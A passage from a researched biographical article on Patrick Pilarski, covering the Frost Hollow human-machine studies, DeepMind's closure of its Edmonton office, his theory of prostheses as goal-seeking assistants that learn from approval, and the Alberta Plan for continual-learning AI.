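Two shorter papers cover parts of the same project. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the machine pairs. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) reports the same 90 trials, so it does not independently confirm the results. Brenneis and colleagues called the study a pilot and recommended a larger one with inexperienced participants, a direct measure of trust and a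 comparison with a co-agent trained in advance.

### The closure and what followed

DeepMind's plan to close the office became public on 24 January 2023, days after Google announced about 12,000 job cuts. According to an internal memo described in Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*, engineers and researchers could move to another DeepMind office, while the company would lay off people in various support roles.

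The company said in a statement to Global News that it closed the Edmonton office because this was the only international site DeepMind managed itself, which made it "far more resource-intensive to operate". It kept its Montreal and Toronto offices, which were inside Google's.

Snyder and Hemmadi (2023), in *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*, suggested another reason: the Edmonton office did not focus on large language models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Google was hurrying to produce rival products based on such models. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, thought it "entirely possible" that this had played a part but stressed that he was speculating as an outsider.

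Sutton's later remarks give the suggestion some support. He told Hemmadi that he had never managed to persuade DeepMind's senior leaders to concentrate on continual learning, which he, Bowling and Pilarski had put at the centre of the Alberta Plan in August 2022. But if DeepMind had lost interest in its Edmonton researchers, it would hardly have offered them jobs elsewhere. Both explanations can be true. The building made Edmonton the most expensive site to keep, and the turn to language models may have made the research there seem less worth the expense.

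Sutton announced that all three leaders would stay in Alberta. Pilarski did not respond to reporters' questions. He returned to full-time university work, and the only business roles he now lists are consulting and board or advisory posts.

At first, many people in Alberta's technology industry saw the closure as a blow. Snyder (2023) reported it as one in *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province’s AI sector*, and Linke called it a "brand hit for the region". Within days, Sutton disagreed, telling Snyder (2023) in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* that the decision was "really worse for them than it is for us".

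By September 2025 the local evidence supported Sutton's view. Hemmadi found that almost all the former staff still lived in Edmonton. Kearney, a research scientist at the office, had learned of the coming changes on the day of her doctoral defence and lost her job the following Monday. That March she founded Artificial Agency with Brian Tanner and two other DeepMind colleagues. The company makes AI tools for game developers, such as characters that can hold complex conversations, and it had raised US$16 million and employed 25 people. Adam White, who co-wrote the Frost Hollow paper, co-founded RL Core Technologies, which uses reinforcement learning to run water-treatment plants. The two start-ups together employed more people than DeepMind Alberta ever had.

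Sony hired several former staff for a small Alberta hub, and Amii and the university also hired some. Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit that supports young researchers. A week after the closure became public, Amii and the university announced $30 million for 20 new faculty positions.

This recovery does not show that DeepMind's departure helped Edmonton. The office had given local researchers a reason to stay and had brought others back, including Tanner, who had moved to Winnipeg. It also offered more computing power and more experienced colleagues than a university lab, and a start-up that sells software does not replace the basic research done there. By September 2025, two of Artificial Agency's four founders had left the company, one of them to return to DeepMind at its Montreal office.

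## His case for treating machines as partners, and the Alberta Plan

The adaptive arm and the Frost Hollow co-agent both pair a person with a machine that is still learning. Pilarski has a general theory about such pairs, an early version of which appears in the slides for a talk at a Barbados workshop in April 2015. *Solving Artificial Intelligence (AI) with help from Intelligence Amplification (IA)* (Pilarski and Sutton, 2015) describes two "doors" to AI. Researchers can build a goal-seeking machine from scratch, or they can enhance a goal-seeking agent that already exists, such as a person. The main problem with the second approach is communication between two complicated systems that keep changing.

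The second approach is intelligence amplification, the use of machine intelligence to increase what a person can perceive, decide and do. The term goes back to the 1950s and 1960s. Pilarski and Sutton added the proposal that an enhancing device should have its own goals. With four of Pilarski's students, they developed this into a full argument about artificial arms in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017). The paper argues that a prosthesis should be an agent, meaning an autonomous system that seeks goals.

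### The director and the assistant

Pilarski and colleagues call the wearer the director and the prosthesis the assistant. They have in mind a good office assistant, who anticipates what the boss will need and so requires few instructions. Agency, in their definition, is the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals. They list five attributes of it, which either partner may have. Consider how each might apply to a powered hand whose owner drinks coffee every morning:

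1. **Being a mechanism.** A given muscle signal always closes the hand at a given speed.
2. **Adapting.** The hand learns that its owner usually closes it just after the arm stops moving forward, and it prepares the grip.
3. **Having a goal.** The hand tries to earn its owner's approval, and closes when it expects her to approve.
4. **Modelling the partner as adapting.** The hand detects that she has begun to rely on its timing, so it keeps the timing steady.
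5. **Modelling the partner as having goals.** The hand infers that she wants to drink, so it keeps the mug level after gripping it.

Commercial pattern recognition has the second attribute, and the arm that Pilarski trained with approval keys in 2011 had the third. The fourth and fifth came from the user. A person who knows that an arm is learning can give it clearer signals, and in Edwards's experiments, users who best understood the learning system tended to act in ways that helped it.

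The theory links agency to capacity, which is how well the pair performs on some measure, such as how long a task takes. More agency on either side is supposed to raise the pair's maximum capacity, the best it could ever do. Its realised capacity is what it achieves today. To close the gap, the partners need communicative capital, the shared means of communication they build by working together. For the coffee drinker, this includes the hand's predictions about her and her own knowledge of what makes the hand close. Building this capital takes effort, much as people sometimes have to stop a conversation to define a word.

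### Learning from approval

An assistant with its own goals might pursue the wrong ones. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that a prosthesis could begin with a few simple aims, such as not overheating its motors, while seeking the director's approval. Over time, approval would align its behaviour with what the director wants, and the director could override its other aims.

They imagine this happening in stages. At first, the owner can signal only approval or disapproval. The hand then learns which facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice tend to precede these signals, so that a frown can replace a button press. The owner uses these cues to teach it simple commands, and later uses the commands to teach it shorthand for longer tasks.

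In the first stage, the hand would learn much as the 2011 arm did, and a small calculation shows where this could fail. Suppose approval is worth +1, disapproval is worth −1, and staying open earns 0. The owner wants to grip the mug on seven reaches out of ten and push it aside on the other three, and the hand's sensors can't distinguish the two. The average value of closing is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

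This is better than 0, so a hand that maximises approval will close every time and be wrong on three reaches in ten. More approval of the same kind won't help. The hand needs a better sensor, or a signal from its owner that means "not this time", which would be a piece of communicative capital.

### Does more agency help?

Pilarski and colleagues draw curves that show capacity rising with agency, but the curves are schematic and have no units. Although some of their diagrams include real results, such as Edwards's switching data, nobody has measured the curves themselves. The researchers list how to measure agency among their open questions.

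Their clearest experimental support comes from a 2014 study by Parker and colleagues. A blindfolded person in noise-cancelling headphones moved an extra robotic arm back and forth in a confined space, trying to get close to the walls without touching them. The arm gave either no feedback, feedback on contact, or feedback in proportion to a learned prediction of contact. With predictive feedback, the motors drew significantly less current from pushing against the walls, and the user crossed the space more often. This supports giving an arm predictions, the second attribute. The evidence for giving it goals is weaker, and Mathewson and Pilarski's 2016 experiment suggested that the benefits might come with extra mental effort.

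The 2017 paper also claims that a goal-seeking assistant "strictly increases the maximum capacity of a partnership", provided the director treats it as one. This claim is hard to refute, because if such an arm performs badly, its defenders can always reply that the pair has not yet built enough communicative capital. Wearers care about the capacity they actually achieve, which can fall even if the maximum rises. *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed successor, dropped the word "strictly" and acknowledged that partners who interfere with each other may achieve less than the sum of what each could do alone.

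An arm that acts on its own may also be hard to predict, though there is some evidence that people can adapt. When Edwards's arm switched joints by itself, users began to anticipate the switches and often moved the next joint before they heard the cue.

It is less clear whether people would feel that such an arm was part of their body. Pilarski and colleagues call it an open concern whether a person will accept an action they did not command. In response, they draw on Michael Gazzaniga's research with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one experiment, researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controls speech, and snow to the right half. The patient picked a picture of a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left, then explained that the shovel was for cleaning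 out the chicken shed. The left half had made up a reason for an action it had not started. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the same tendency might help wearers experience a prosthesis's actions as their own, though they think some sensory feedback would probably be necessary.

This reply is weak because the patient's hand was a living part of the body, and choosing an odd picture did no harm. Someone whose artificial hand has just spilled hot coffee will want it to stop, however their brain explains the spill.

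Guide dogs are a better comparison. A guide dog must disobey a command that would lead its owner into danger, and trainers consider an overly obedient dog a failure. But an instructor who understands both dog and owner must train them, which suggests that a goal-seeking arm would need considerable clinical support.

Mathewson and colleagues left out the split-brain comparison and added a list of limitations. Learning algorithms attached to a person's body need much stronger evidence of safety. The machine's goals have to match the person's, and it has to adapt before the person gives up on it. Both papers call for experiments that vary the agency of each partner separately. One method is a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which a hidden person plays a highly capable machine.

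### Prostheses and joint action

Psychologists call it joint action when people coordinate their movements to change something around them, as when two people carry a table. Dawson, Parker and colleagues (2022) asked in *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships Between Humans and Upper Limb Prostheses* whether a person and a prosthesis can do the same. Pilarski was the senior author, and his website lists the paper as published at a robotics conference in Heidelberg in September 2024.

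The team did not run a new experiment. They took a published definition of joint action and checked three kinds of controller against it. The definition requires each partner to represent its own task and the shared goal, to monitor what is happening, and to make predictions. It also requires something that smooths coordination, such as signals between the partners. The human partner met nearly all these conditions, but the machines did not:

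| What the machine does | Fixed switching list | Pattern recognition | Adaptive switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the shared goal | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Monitors the person's actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts the person's actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts its own actions | No | No | No |
| Keeps improving its predictions during use | No | No | Yes |

The "possibly" entries depend on how one describes the goal. Both learning controllers may represent the goal of moving the arm to a certain position, but probably neither represents the goal of folding a towel. Dawson and colleagues conclude that a fixed controller is best understood as a tool, and that joint action may occur with the learning controllers when the goal is simple enough.

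They recommend that a prosthesis give its wearer more information about what its controller is doing, without adding too much mental effort. They also note that a reinforcement-learning arm with an external reward would represent a goal. Their comparison didn't include one, so it left out the kind of prosthesis most favoured in the 2017 argument.

### The Alberta Plan

In August 2022, while they still led DeepMind's Edmonton office, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski set out a research programme for the next five to ten years in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. They wrote it jointly, and the text does not indicate who wrote which part.

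The agent in the plan sends actions to the world and receives observations and a reward. It has to learn everything from these three signals. It has four main parts:

- **Perception** condenses past experience into a summary of the present situation.
- **Policies** choose what to do.
- **Value functions** predict how much reward will follow.
- **A transition model** predicts how the world will respond, so the agent can plan in the background while it continues to act.

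Sutton and colleagues described their approach as contrary to current practice. They gave low priority to prepared training sets and human assistance because they expected methods that depend on these to benefit less as computing power grows. They also rejected the usual division between training and use. Their agent learns and plans a little at every step, with limited computing power, in a world that may contain other agents.

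Steps 1 to 6 rebuild the basic methods of reinforcement learning so that they can run indefinitely. The first step concerns a very simple problem, predicting a number from a fixed list of features while the right answer drifts. After each prediction, the agent adjusts the weight $w^i$ that it gives to feature $i$:

$$w^i_{t+1} = w^i_t + \alpha^i_t\,(y^*_t - y_t)\,\tilde{x}^i_t$$

Here $y^*_t - y_t$ is the prediction error, $\tilde{x}^i_t$ is the feature's rescaled value, and $\alpha^i_t$ is the step size, which determines how far the weight moves. Experts often choose one step size for all the features, but Sutton and colleagues want the agent to learn a separate one for each.

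Suppose an arm predicts grip force from a muscle signal and the room temperature. Both features have the value 1, and the prediction is 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.2 for the muscle signal and 0.01 for the temperature, their weights rise by 0.1 and 0.005. The arm therefore learns quickly from the muscle signal and very slowly from the temperature.

Step 2 adds the search for new features. Steps 3 and 4 extend the work to GVF predictions and to actor-critic control, the method Pilarski used in 2011. Steps 5 and 6 replace the discounted total of future reward with the average reward per step, which suits an agent whose task never ends.

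Steps 7 to 9 add planning and a first complete prototype. In step 10, the agent starts to set itself subtasks. A household robot's subtask might be to get a cup into its hand. The robot learns how to do this and when to stop, then learns to predict the result. It can then plan with "pick up the cup" as a single move instead of hundreds of motor commands. In step 11, called Oak, the agent continually checks which of its features, subtasks and predictions are useful and replaces the rest.

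Step 12, intelligence amplification, is the part of the plan closest to Pilarski's own research. The aim is to show that an agent like the one in step 10 can help a second agent make better decisions faster. Sutton and colleagues propose starting with an "exo-cerebellum", named after a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, which would mainly supply predictions. They would then build an "exo-cortex" that also plans and forms policies. This is the second door of the 2015 talk. Pilarski also spoke on "Creating an Exocerebellum" in June 2024, according to *Selected Talks*.

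Sutton and colleagues cite Frost Hollow as a preliminary example of intelligence amplification. It falls far short of step 12, since its co-agent made one prediction and did no planning, and the human partner scored no better with it. Sutton and colleagues also warn that the plan's last steps are the least concrete and will probably change a great deal.

### Progress and the challenge from language models

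The plan's timetable ends between 2027 and 2032. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two discuss their plan for Oak in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Founding the lab shows Sutton's commitment to the Oak architecture but isn't evidence that it works.

Most of the AI industry has instead pursued large language models, which learn first from enormous collections of human writing. By 2026 these models had become the most capable general AI systems. They rely on the offline learning and prepared data that the plan gives low priority. They have also continued to improve with more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the plan's reason for avoiding such data.

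Sutton answered this objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that language models imitate people instead of working out what to do, and that without a goal "there's no right thing to say". He said learning from experience is the method that scales. His answer is weaker now that developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which gives the models a goal during training.

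The argument for learning during use is stronger. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in service, so they do not adapt to the person using it. This limitation matters a great deal for an artificial arm, because no collection of text describes how one wearer's muscles tire over an afternoon.

### Pilarski's public statements

Pilarski discussed the plan with the journalist Craig S. Smith on the podcast Eye on A.I. on 7 March 2025. The programme's summary calls the plan a "bold roadmap" to artificial general intelligence and describes reinforcement learning as a better path there than pre-trained models. It also presents continual learning as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old skills as it learns new ones. The wording is the programme's, and Sutton and colleagues do not use the term "artificial general intelligence" in the plan. The summary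 does not show how strongly Pilarski himself would argue against language models.

Pilarski's views on general AI are easy to confuse with those of Sutton, who has said more about it. For example, in Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, Sutton puts the chance of someone creating a human-like AI by 2030 at about one in four.

In an interview published by Amii, Pilarski told his colleague Alona Fyshe that devices worn on the body are the best place to study the future of AI because person and machine adapt to each other so directly. He compared training an artificial limb by giving it approval to training a puppy. He said that the arms that learn by observing their users, without asking for feedback, had been "really successful".

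In medicine, he said the lab would work over the next five years on prostheses that surgeons attach directly to the skeleton. Surgeons would also reroute nerves to carry more signals in both directions, and new learning algorithms would interpret those signals. Amii's *Are Prosthetics About to Get a WHOLE LOT Smarter?* (2025) describes how the lab treats the people who test its arms as members of the research team.

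His clearest remarks on regulation concern medical devices. He told Fyshe that a prosthetic arm should not stop working because its wearer drives under a bridge and loses phone signal. He wants the intelligence to run on the device itself, in a form that users own and trust and regulators can certify. He contrasted this with the trend towards very large systems that run on global infrastructure. An arm that keeps changing after approval is difficult to certify. He named regulation as one of the main challenges of the next ten years, along with technical and social ones.

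Pilarski has said little in public about the wider risks of AI, and Eye on A.I. lists neither risk nor regulation among the topics of his interview. He comes closest to a position in one sentence of the Alberta Plan, where he, Sutton and a third co-author accept that every powerful technology can be abused, but say they are convinced that more far-sighted and complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world". They give no argument for this, and they don't discuss who should choose the reward that such an agent pursues, though in the 2017 paper on prostheses the wearer chooses it.
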